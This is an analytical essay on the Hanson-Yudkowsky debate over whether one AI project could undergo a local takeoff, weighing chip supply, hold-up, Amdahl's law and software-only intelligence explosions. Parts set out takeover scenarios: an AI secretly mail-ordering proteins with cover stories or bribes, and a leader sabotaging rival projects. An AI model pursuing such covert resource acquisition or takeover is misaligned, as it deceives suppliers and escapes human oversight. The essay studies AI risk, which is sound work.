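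Hanson later guessed that an AI would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that programmers would first spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point, and that it would then need to grow by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology. The twenty insights that Hanson thought far too few would have produced millionfold growth, which is six orders of magnitude, so by Yudkowsky's reckoning they would have been enough. Much of the disagreement was about how much an AI must grow before it no longer needs anyone else.

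Yudkowsky also had a fallback argument, that AIs as a group would outgrow humanity even if no single project outgrew the rest. He reasoned that even if AIs traded freely with one another, they couldn't install their improvements in human brains, so humans would be like a country in which nobody can invest. Hanson answered that AIs would rely on law and property to keep the peace among themselves, and would find it hard to exclude humans without damaging those institutions.

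Yudkowsky was right that AIs have trouble exchanging their internal knowledge. Developers still have no general way to copy what one large model has learned directly into a model of a different design. But they can train a new model on an older one's answers, and methods spread between companies through papers and staff who change jobs. Most leading language models also use variants of one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Rivals can therefore copy a good deal from each other without exchanging their models' internal knowledge.

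### Ordering proteins by post

Hanson had argued that an AI would struggle to build equipment secretly if production were spread across many firms. In the comments under "Whither Manufacturing?", Yudkowsky replied that an AI somewhat better than humans at dealing with people could invent cover stories or pay bribes. Most laboratories already ordered their proteins instead of making them, and he thought a smart AI could do the same without raising alarm.

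Hanson said that taking over the world might need more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky asked why, since ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins in living cells, are fairly general molecular factories and can already make copies of themselves. Hanson replied that he only wanted to highlight how much intelligence this assumed. A week-old program that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

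In 2011 Yudkowsky gave more detail. The AI would work out how proteins fold, email a DNA sequence to a company, and receive the finished proteins within 72 hours. To an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, those three days would last about 8,000 years. An audience member objected that the AI would still have to move at the speed of the people it dealt with, and that mines and factories take a long time to build however fast the builder thinks.

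Yudkowsky answered with a story about aliens watching the first humans. One alien says that intelligence won't help these creatures much, because their brains can't control their ribosomes. But humans built factories to make things without using their ribosomes, far faster than evolution had produced the ribosomes. Hanson granted that a machine with as much mental capacity as the rest of civilisation could do a great deal, but asked how it would get that capacity.

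In this scenario the AI needs a supplier, but only briefly. For the plan to work, the supplier must fill the order, and the proteins must do what the AI intended. The second condition is in some tension with "Total Nano Domination", where Yudkowsky criticised the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler for assuming that failed parts are easy to find. If every failed design required another three-day order, a hundred rounds of testing would take 300 days, and thinking faster would not shorten the deliveries. An AI could send many designs at once, but a larger order is easier to notice.

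In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold made great progress on protein folding, predicting the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It became a valuable tool for biologists, but it did not enable DeepMind to build a self-copying industry, so folding was evidently only one of the obstacles. However, the AI Yudkowsky described would also be far better than people at inventing new molecular machines, and AlphaFold does not test that ability.

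A slower takeoff would give suppliers more chances to notice what was happening. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 that his core argument would still hold if a foom took two years instead of a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Secrecy is much harder for a company that has to order hundreds of thousands of chips than for a team in a basement.

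### Intel's engineers and their computers

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Tim Tyler, a reader, argued during the debate that this was already self-improvement, since engineers use computers to design better computers. If he was right, this loop had been running for decades without a foom, which would support Hanson.

Yudkowsky replied on 5 December in "Sustained Strong Recursion". He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, or if someone gave them computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that very little would change. If the doubling time was eighteen months, it might become nineteen with the old computers and seventeen with the future ones. Intel probably spent much more on salaries and factories than on computers for its engineers, so the faster computers its chips made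 possible would speed up its own research only a little.

He contrasted this with an economy in which the engineers themselves run on the chips they design. In the ordinary world, computer speed grows exponentially with time, or *s* = *e*^*t* in convenient units. Yudkowsky proposed that it really grows with the amount of time researchers spend thinking and experimenting, which he called *y*. If the researchers run on the chips, faster chips give them more of this time per year:

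d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*, which has the solution *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*).

Here *C* is a constant set by the starting point, and *y* becomes infinite when *t* reaches *C*. In a stepwise version, the engineers take eighteen months to double the speed of their chips. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, then four and a half, and the whole infinite series would be over within three years. Yudkowsky knew that physics would stop it long before then. But he noted that if the engineers were running a thousand times faster than humans, even a ten-year standstill in chip research would last less than four days for everyone else.

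Hanson called the model extremely stark and said it left out things that appear in even the simplest standard growth models. He also complained that Yudkowsky never said how large an effect had to be before the loop counted as strong. A few days later he added that a chip expert, Jed Harris, seemed to disagree with Yudkowsky's guess about Intel.

Yudkowsky's guess weakens one historical argument against foom, but it doesn't help a project that buys its chips. If computers weren't holding Intel back, then people and factories probably were. An AI might replace the people, but it would still need the factories. Yudkowsky assumed that robots would improve as fast as chips, so the simulated engineers could do physical work faster as well as think faster. He noted that if physical work were the main limit, the equation should use the rate of progress in sensors and robots instead. That rate could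 be much slower, and the model leaves open whether physical work is the main limit, which is the question that matters most for suppliers.

### Locality after 2008

By 2011, Yudkowsky was describing a project that depended heavily on other people's ideas but shared little in return. He expected the first powerful AI to be a one-off prototype that used a lot of published research and perhaps some published software. He told an audience that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs.

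Hanson said that secrecy does more harm than this suggests. Software companies move to Silicon Valley knowing that departing employees will take secrets with them, because they also learn from their neighbours' leaks. A programming language with many users also improves faster than one with few. Yudkowsky replied that companies seldom trade secrets within a closed club. They mostly either publish their research or keep it to themselves, and a secretive project can read what others publish. This reply, like the example of Google, is a better answer to Hanson than the claim that AIs can't trade, because it only requires that ideas flow into the project faster than they leak out.

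Yudkowsky returned to locality in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked why, if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the leading country does not keep pulling further ahead of the next. He answered that knowledge crosses borders, and countries that are behind can grow quickly by importing it. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzee ancestors, because their useful genes could not spread to the other species. A takeoff could resemble either case, depending on how easily improvements pass from one AI project to another. Hanson had drawn a similar contrast in 2008, so by 2013 he and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what would decide how local a takeoff would be.

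In 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games, and soon beat the versions that had learned from human experts. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, since a fairly simple design had made centuries of human Go knowledge unnecessary. Hanson answered that one game shows little about how many different tools a general mind needs. AlphaGo Zero showed that a project can sometimes do without human data, but the rules of Go let a program check its own results automatically, and DeepMind still needed a large supply of chips from its parent company, Google.

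### How the predictions turned out

Neither man predicted today's AI well. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which later scored their forecasts, credits Yudkowsky for dismissing Cyc and for expecting AI to arrive before brain emulations. It favours Hanson on whether AI developers could share what their systems learn.

Both made mistakes about how to build AI, and those mistakes bear on the question of suppliers. In December 2008 Yudkowsky listed several ways in which people hoped to create AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to raise enough venture capital for a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. He mocked this as hitting the problem with a big rock, and said that he was emphatically not using neural networks himself. Companies have since succeeded with a very similar approach. His preferred route, a few deep insights and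 modest hardware, would have needed far less from outside suppliers.

Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He was wrong about the method, since large language models get much of their ability by training on raw text. But people wrote most of that text, so he was right to tell Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humans already know.

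Unlike Hanson, Yudkowsky correctly expected a single system to have general ability. He thought an AI that matched humans at only one complex job would be as odd as an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

Events have favoured Hanson on speed. Yudkowsky expected an AI's self-improvement either to stall or to run away, and thought it very unlikely to proceed at a pace that humans would find natural. He allowed that researchers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability before it could improve itself, but said that this would count against him to some degree. This is roughly what has happened over the past several years. He also did not expect programmers to be able to push an AI past the level of a very smart human without setting off an intelligence explosion. In 2026 the best models outdo most specialists at some kinds of work, and no project has left the others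 behind.

AI models now write much of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research, so the self-improvement loop Yudkowsky described is at least partly in place. Assessments from a few years ago that treated self-improvement as not yet begun are out of date on that point. The loop is running in several competing companies at once, and they all buy their chips from much the same suppliers.

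## When do bought inputs limit how fast a project can grow?

A project that buys its inputs can grow faster than the wider economy. OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses, yet according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A short calculation shows how long a buyer can sustain such growth by taking a larger share of suppliers' output.

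### From a small share to the whole supply

Suppose a project buys a fraction *s* of the world's supply of some input, such as AI chips. Its purchases grow by a factor *D* each year, and total supply grows by a smaller factor *G*. After *t* years its share is *s* × (*D*/*G*)^*t*. The project needs the whole supply when its share reaches 1, which happens after

*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*D*/*G*) years.

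If the project starts with 5% of supply, and each year its purchases triple while supply grows by half, then its share doubles annually and reaches 100% at *t* = ln 20 / ln 2, or about 4.3 years.

| Year | Project's purchases | World supply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 1 | 15 | 150 | 10% |
| 2 | 45 | 225 | 20% |
| 3 | 135 | 338 | 40% |
| 4 | 405 | 506 | 80% |

A few months after year 4, the project can no longer triple its purchases. Purchases can then grow only as fast as supply, at 50% a year. No one could have predicted this limit from the project's earlier growth rate.

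A project's starting share of the supply matters much less than the gap between the two growth rates. A project that starts with a millionth of the supply, like the imaginary station Birch, would need about 20 years at the same rates. That is less than five times as long as the project that starts at 5%, a share 50,000 times larger. If supply grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold, the project that starts at 5% would need 16 years.

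The supply of AI chips has grown faster than in either example. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) considers a case in which the top two developers together have 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches roughly 80% within five. By the formula, they would need all of the world's AI computing power after 5.6 years. If the world's total grows 3.3-fold a year instead of threefold, this takes 8.4 years, so any such date is very rough.

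A rich enough buyer can pay suppliers to expand, but then the limit becomes money instead of chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculated that once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the supply, quadrupling their computing power every year would require this spending to more than double annually. Starting from 1% and doubling every year, it would exceed today's world output in under seven years. Spending could grow that much only if AI greatly sped up the whole economy.

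The limit protects the rest of the economy better than it protects the project's rivals. A project that bought every AI chip would leave none for its rivals, which is close to a local takeoff within the AI industry. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) imagined a race to build brain emulations and found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He listed relations with key suppliers among the factors that would decide who did well. Carl Shulman replied that the first successful team would buy up much of the existing hardware in several countries and run copies of its workers on it. The team would still depend on suppliers for new machines, but so would its rivals, who would have fewer existing machines to use.

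### Prices and waiting times

Most projects would run into trouble long before they needed the whole supply, because a project has to outbid more of the other buyers as its share rises. *D* in the formula is measured in chips, so higher chip prices reduce the effect of a tripled budget. If prices rose 30% every year, a project that tripled its spending each year would get only 2.3 times as many chips each year. In the worked example, it would then take about seven years to need the whole supply instead of 4.3.

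Something like this happened in early 2026, when the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30%. Epoch AI thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for a data centre called Colossus 1 and part of a second one. This was more than Anthropic had spent on computing in all of 2025, and the price may have included a large premium. But high prices also attract new supply. Later in the year, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Anthropic's spending on computing was still growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so a buyer can grow very fast without prices rising forever.

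How much of a project's gain goes to its suppliers depends on whether the suppliers compete. Suppose one project's software lets it earn $3 from an hour of chip time, while its rivals earn $2. A sole supplier could charge the project almost $3 and keep nearly all of the extra dollar. If many suppliers compete, the project can outbid its rivals by paying slightly more than $2, and it keeps most of the extra dollar. At that price, the rivals would lose money on every hour they rented. Expensive chips can therefore slow a leader's growth while widening its lead.

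Waiting times are harder to get around. A new chip plant takes years to build, so over a few months the supply of chips is limited to what existing plants can make. A project that started with 5% of supply and doubled its needs every month would need all of it in 4.3 months, long before a new plant could be finished. Faster growth would bring the project to that limit sooner, but the plant would take just as long to build. Waiting times therefore most constrain the very fast takeoffs that Yudkowsky had in mind.

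### Suppliers that change the terms

A supplier may also wait until the buyer cannot leave and then demand a better deal, which economists call the hold-up problem. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the problem with a printing press, though in this case the buyer exploits the supplier. The press's owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers running costs of $1,500 and the $4,000 daily cost of the press itself. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and push the rent down to nearly $3,500, taking almost $2,000 a day from the owner.

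The owner can also pressure the publisher, for example by claiming that the press has broken down. This works well against a newspaper, which cannot wait for a court to settle the dispute. Klein and colleagues observed that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not, because a book can be late and a press anywhere in the country can print it.

An AI project in a takeoff would be more like the newspaper. A month's delay leaves a company that doubles in size every year about 6% smaller than it would have been, and one that doubles every month 50% smaller. A supplier that could cause such a delay could therefore charge a great deal to deliver on time.

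The usual remedies are long contracts and vertical integration, in which one company owns both stages of production. A court can enforce a contract, and a supplier may also honour it to keep future business. But no contract can cover everything that might go wrong, and lawsuits are slow and expensive. Klein and colleagues argued that as equipment becomes more specialised to one customer, the cost of relying on contracts rises faster than the cost of owning the equipment, so integration becomes more common.

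Ronald Coase was less worried about hold-up. He began this line of research in 1937 with *The Nature of the Firm*, which asked why companies exist when people could buy everything on the market. *The holdup game* (2020) recounts that he considered whether hold-up was why General Motors bought Fisher Body, which made its car bodies, and decided that contracts were generally good enough to prevent it. Klein replied that Coase's view of contracting was too simple.

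Even if Coase was right about ordinary industries, an expected takeoff would weaken one of the protections he relied on. A supplier that wants to keep a customer for twenty years has a good reason to treat it fairly. If the supplier thinks the customer will soon be able to make everything itself, it has little future business to lose and should charge as much as it can now. Integration gives only limited protection, because an AI company that starts designing its own chips still needs a foundry to make them. Being able to switch between families of chips, as Anthropic can, is cheaper than integration.

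### Why outside work caps the speed of improvement

So far the project has only had to worry about getting enough of an input. It may also have to wait for outsiders every time it tries to improve. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law makes precise Yudkowsky's point that a group's cascades run only through its own work. Suppose a fraction *f* of each development cycle happens outside the project and never speeds up, while the project does everything else *m* times faster. Then

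speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*m*).

However large *m* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*f*.

A project might have a 100-day cycle and spend 20 of those days waiting for a supplier to make test chips. If AI makes the other 80 days of work ten times faster, the cycle shrinks to 28 days and the project improves about 3.6 times as fast as before. The supplier's share of the cycle rises from a fifth to more than two thirds. Making the in-house work a hundred times faster would raise the project's speed of improvement to only 4.8 times the original. Even if that work took no time, the project would improve only 5 times as fast, because it would still wait 20 days for the chips.

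*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same rule to chip design. If engineers spend 20% of their time producing candidate designs, and AI makes this part 20 times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.235 times as fast. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper cautions that the steps in real work do not all happen one after another. A project can often design its next chip while it waits for the current one.

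A project can also get more from each delivery it waits for. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, which describes using extra workers to do more in the same time. A project with fast AI designers might send a foundry fifty test chips at once instead of one. It would learn more from each batch, but it would still have to wait for the results before using them to plan the next.

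The cap disappears if outside work adds to the project's own progress and the project doesn't have to wait for it. Yudkowsky's arithmetic about Engelbart was of this kind, since it added the group's 1% of progress to the world's 99%. If a project gets a fifth of its progress from outsiders and makes its own work ten times faster, its total progress becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 10, or 8.2 times the old rate, and the total can keep rising without limit as its own work speeds up. If the project had to wait for the outside fifth, the same speedup would make it only 3.6 times faster. Other people's published ideas mostly add to a project's progress, but it usually has to wait for a foundry's work unless better software can make up for the missing chips.

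A project could also lend its AI to the foundry, which might then deliver chips sooner. The foundry's other customers would probably get theirs sooner too, much as Hanson expected gains to spread.

Growth economists make a similar argument about whole economies. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* discusses a model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which the tasks that machines do badly, or "weak links", hold back everything else. In their figures, AI raises output by only about 4% by 2040, and explosive growth might not be noticeable until after 2100. The essay points out that the model's basic parts are not specific to AI. If AI learns to do these tasks well, the weak links go away, and much of the disagreement is about how soon that will happen.

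### Could a country outgrow the world?

A country has many of its suppliers inside its borders, so it should be better placed than a company to outgrow the rest of the world. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) concludes that the leading AI country probably could do so, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

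Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so a country that is eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. Davidson argued that this would change once AI and robots could do nearly all work. A country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would get faster as the economy got bigger. In his simple model, output at time *t* is

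*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *cY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *c* is a constant. A country that starts out twice as large also grows at twice the percentage rate, so its lead keeps widening until it produces almost everything. Davidson acknowledged that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

Trade makes the condition stricter. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries producing the rest traded with each other, their larger combined economy would outgrow it. A country or group of allies therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world this way. Davidson thought the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

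Davidson then considered the objection that no country is self-sufficient. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. He supposed that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the American share unchanged. The country could also separate gradually, without its output ever shrinking. If output later doubled every year or faster, a temporary loss would matter little compared with permanent dominance.

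This answer depends on both sides losing about equally. Suppose the United States has 55% of world output, and a break cuts its output to a third of its previous level but everyone else's only to a half. Its share falls to 45%, and the rest of the world is on course to outgrow it. Which side would lose more depends on who makes the inputs that are hardest to replace.

Davidson took copying more seriously. Countries that are behind can copy discoveries the leader had to make from scratch, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to foreign manufacturers. The first advanced robots might then be built in Germany and other countries, and would build more robots there.

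In the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one critic argued that copying happens at human speed. If the leader is advancing a hundred times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere may need months to take apart and understand its latest product, which will be obsolete by then. Davidson answered that those engineers would have AI too. The critic thought AI from six months earlier would be far too weak to help, and Davidson agreed that this was quite plausible during a rapid burst of software progress. But he thought that others would get AI about as good as the leader's once the burst ended, and that they would have time to catch up if building up industry still took many years.

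Davidson and the critic also argued about whether ASML could hold out for a better deal from the leading AI company. Davidson thought ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months, and deal with the runner-up instead. The critic suggested that the leader could buy ASML, steal its data, or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that theft would work, because ASML keeps secrets on offline computers and in its employees' heads. He thought going to the suppliers would take many months, because ASML's factories contain many years' worth of the suppliers' output. He was more impressed by the idea that the leader might sabotage every other AI project, which would leave ASML with no other buyer to wait for.

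Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace questioned whether a larger economy would let a country dominate others. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson acknowledged that his essay had overlooked this, and replied that a large enough technological lead might eventually let a country disable its enemies' weapons. That possibility is much more speculative than the economic argument.

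Davidson thought a single company was less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still found it surprisingly plausible. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, such as machines and buildings. If a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of this capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. He originally expected each doubling to take about a year once AI matched humans, so the same growth would take nine years and give rivals plenty of time. After talking to his critics, he decided that the company might have much better AI, and therefore faster-growing factories, by the time the race began. This made the scenario more plausible to him, but he would still bet against it.

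### What each side has to assume

In a comment on Hanson's "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky described how the answer might vary between technologies. If progress is smooth, nobody gets far ahead, even when projects keep their work private. If progress is steep, a private project can pull away, but projects that share will stay roughly level. If progress has cliffs, a single discovery can let one project take over, however much everyone has shared. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. Hanson replied that this might work as an argument, but that he had not yet seen Yudkowsky make it.

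Even with a cliff in AI research, a project would still have to wait for outsiders. To fit ten years of ordinary progress into a weekend, it would have to work about 1,800 times faster, so steps outside its control could take no more than about 0.05% of the original time. To fit the same progress into a year, it would have to work ten times faster, and outside steps could take almost 10%. Yudkowsky's fastest scenarios therefore work only if the project already has nearly everything it needs, or can do without it. His slower scenario, a two-year takeoff, leaves time for a fair number of deliveries.

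Hanson's position depends on different assumptions. Suppliers must keep selling to the leader's rivals, even if the leader offers more. Rivals must be able to copy the leader's methods before they go out of date. And each round of improvement must still require new chips or some other input that takes a long time to make. If one project could buy most of the chips in advance and then improve for a year using software alone, its suppliers could do little to slow it down during that year.

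## Could better software alone free a project from its suppliers?

A software-only intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software quickly while the stock of chips stays about the same. A project in such a loop uses chips that others made, but it already has them and progresses by getting more out of each one. The possibility of such a loop is the strongest modern argument for a local takeoff because it is consistent with most of what Hanson wrote about suppliers.

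Yudkowsky's 2008 concept of a hardware overhang was an early form of this idea, but he imagined a small team with ordinary computers. The modern version starts with a company that already has a large share of the world's AI chips.

### A loop that runs on existing chips

Better software can substitute for new hardware in two ways. If a training method needs half as much computation, a project can train a better model on the chips it has. If a model needs half as much computation to run, the project can run twice as many copies. When those copies do AI research, the project has doubled its research staff without hiring anyone, and the larger staff can look for further software improvements.

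But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the loop could be strong enough to overcome this. Whether it is depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality doubles the research output a project gets from its chips. If *r* is above 1, that extra output leads to more than one further doubling, and progress speeds up. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

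If the first doubling takes six months, which is close to the recent pace, ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take the following times:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |

Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, has used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a middle value of about 1.2. At that value the loop speeds up, but it takes more than three years to produce a thousandfold improvement, which is long enough for several rounds of new chips.

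Replacing human researchers with AI might also bring a large one-off increase in research speed. If research suddenly went eight times faster, every time in the table would be an eighth as long. Even with *r* at 0.7, the project would get six doublings, which used to take three years, in the first eleven months, though progress would keep slowing. So a project could gain a great deal on its rivals even if the loop never exploded.

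*r* is hard to measure because AI companies have added researchers and chips at the same time. In recent years, algorithms have become roughly 3.5 times more efficient each year, while research effort has grown about 1.6-fold and the computing power available for research about fourfold. If effort caused all the improvement, 0.68 of a doubling in effort produced 1.8 doublings in software efficiency, and *r* is about 2.7. If effort and computing power matter equally, freezing the stock of chips lowers *r* to about 0.7, and the loop dies out. If better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, *r* rises back to about 1.35. Whether the loop can keep accelerating therefore depends largely on how heavily research relies on chips.

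### Experiments and the ceiling on progress

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they try it, and trying it takes computing power. A million AI researchers who share a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this type of limit with a production function:

*Y* = (*aL*^*p* + (1 − *a*)*K*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *Y* is the speed of software progress, *L* is research effort, *K* is computing power, and *a* sets how much weight effort gets. The number *p* describes how well effort can replace computing power. When *p* is below zero, each input limits what the other can do, and even unlimited effort raises *Y* only to (1 − *a*)^(1/*p*) times *K*. The table gives the speed of progress when *a* is 0.5, both inputs start at 1, and only research effort grows:

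| *p* | 10 times the effort | 1,000 times the effort | Unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI used this function to argue against a software-only explosion, in a post that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes and answers. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of *p* for AI research, so it used one from a study by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval of how easily labour and capital replace each other in American manufacturing. Their result corresponds to a *p* of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that a software-only loop with that value would stall before making AI ten times more efficient.

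Economists' estimates of *p* for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Forethought gave several reasons to expect a higher *p* in AI research. Most of the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply research effort by thousands or more. They also tend to cover short periods, and *p* comes out closer to zero over longer ones, as firms reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. Reorganising a factory might take decades, but AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in weeks.

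The borrowed estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, while an explosion would make the workers smarter and faster too. In a survey that Forethought cited, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best. Their median answer was six times faster. These are only eight guesses, but they suggest that a company could learn much more from the same number of experiments by choosing them better.

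Forethought's most important objection is that *K*, the supposedly fixed input, grows as software improves. Researchers need chips only to run experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't make those any more numerous. Forethought answered that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so that supply can run fewer such experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. This answer is good but not conclusive, because companies hired many more researchers over the same decade, and they may have made up for the smaller number of large experiments.

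In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate *p* directly, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they counted all research computing power equally, effort and computing power came out as good substitutes, with no ceiling. When they adjusted for the growing size of the best models, the two came out as complements, with a ceiling. They could not tell from their data which version was right. The two estimates disagree for the same reason that Forethought and the sceptic do.

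The ceiling also depends on *a*, which is simply assumed to be 0.5 in most of the argument. With *p* at −0.4, the ceiling is 2.4 if *a* is 0.3 and 20 if *a* is 0.7. A higher *a* would mean that companies are currently shorter of good researchers than of chips. Computing power has been growing much faster than staff, so it would be a coincidence if the two were exactly in balance.

Forethought judged a ceiling below 10 implausible because unlimited researchers could do so much to design better experiments and stop bad ones early. It therefore thought *p* was most likely between −0.2 and 0, and expected a shortage of computing power to matter little early in an explosion but possibly a lot later. It gave a 10–40% chance that AI software could improve at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Forethought called its paper a rough research note, and its judgement about the ceiling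 is an intuition that sceptics may not share. But even a 10% chance would be high for an event that could make one company's suppliers almost irrelevant for a year.

Data is another outside input that might run short. AI companies have relied on rapidly growing amounts of it, and Forethought accepted that this growth can't continue. But part of software progress is learning the same abilities from less data, so the loop does not need the supply to keep growing. The weakness in this answer is that all estimates of *r* depend on past software progress, which happened while the supply was growing.

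### Software, chip technology and the whole industry

If software can't sustain an explosion by itself, AI could also improve the hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and his Forethought colleagues Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes explosions by how much of the supply chain AI speeds up. In a software explosion, AI improves only the algorithms. In a chip-technology explosion, it also designs better chips, which foundries then have to make. In a full-industry explosion, AI also builds and runs the factories, which increases the number of chips.

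Adding better chip designs to better software makes an explosion more likely but slower, and adding new chip plants does so again. A company can install new software on all its machines within days, while a new chip design takes months to get through a foundry, and a new plant takes years.

Each addition also spreads power more widely. A software explosion could leave power with one country or even one company, because whoever has the best AI and enough chips needs little else. In a chip-technology explosion, chip designers, foundries and the countries they operate in would also have something essential to sell. An explosion of the whole industry would need huge amounts of materials and energy and many factories, which would favour countries with a lot of industry. Hanson's argument about suppliers therefore applies fully to an explosion of the whole industry and hardly at all to a software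 explosion.

Even a software explosion would be local only if it widened the leader's advantage over other companies that have their own chips. When *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, a company with a three-month lead starts with software about 1.4 times as efficient as its closest rival's. Eighteen months into its explosion, the leader's software is almost five times as efficient as the rival's. A rival with five times as many chips could still match the leader, and one that copied the leader's methods could catch up sooner. When *r* is below 1, the same three-month lead matters less as progress slows.

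### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

The best evidence about whether the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training, staffing and test scores, including scores for unreleased models.

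Using a combined index of scores on well-specified tasks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

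Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained that doubling the speed of overall progress takes a much larger increase in research effort. A model's ability depends on its training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If software used to provide between half and two thirds of the progress, and growth in training computing power didn't change, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra then assumed that *p* is 0 and that effort and experiments matter equally, which means that effort has to increase by roughly the square of the increase in speed. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, that is about four to nine times as much effort. She settled on about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic employees' informal estimates averaged around twelve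 times.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, had instead used the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but if the new code was as good as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output.

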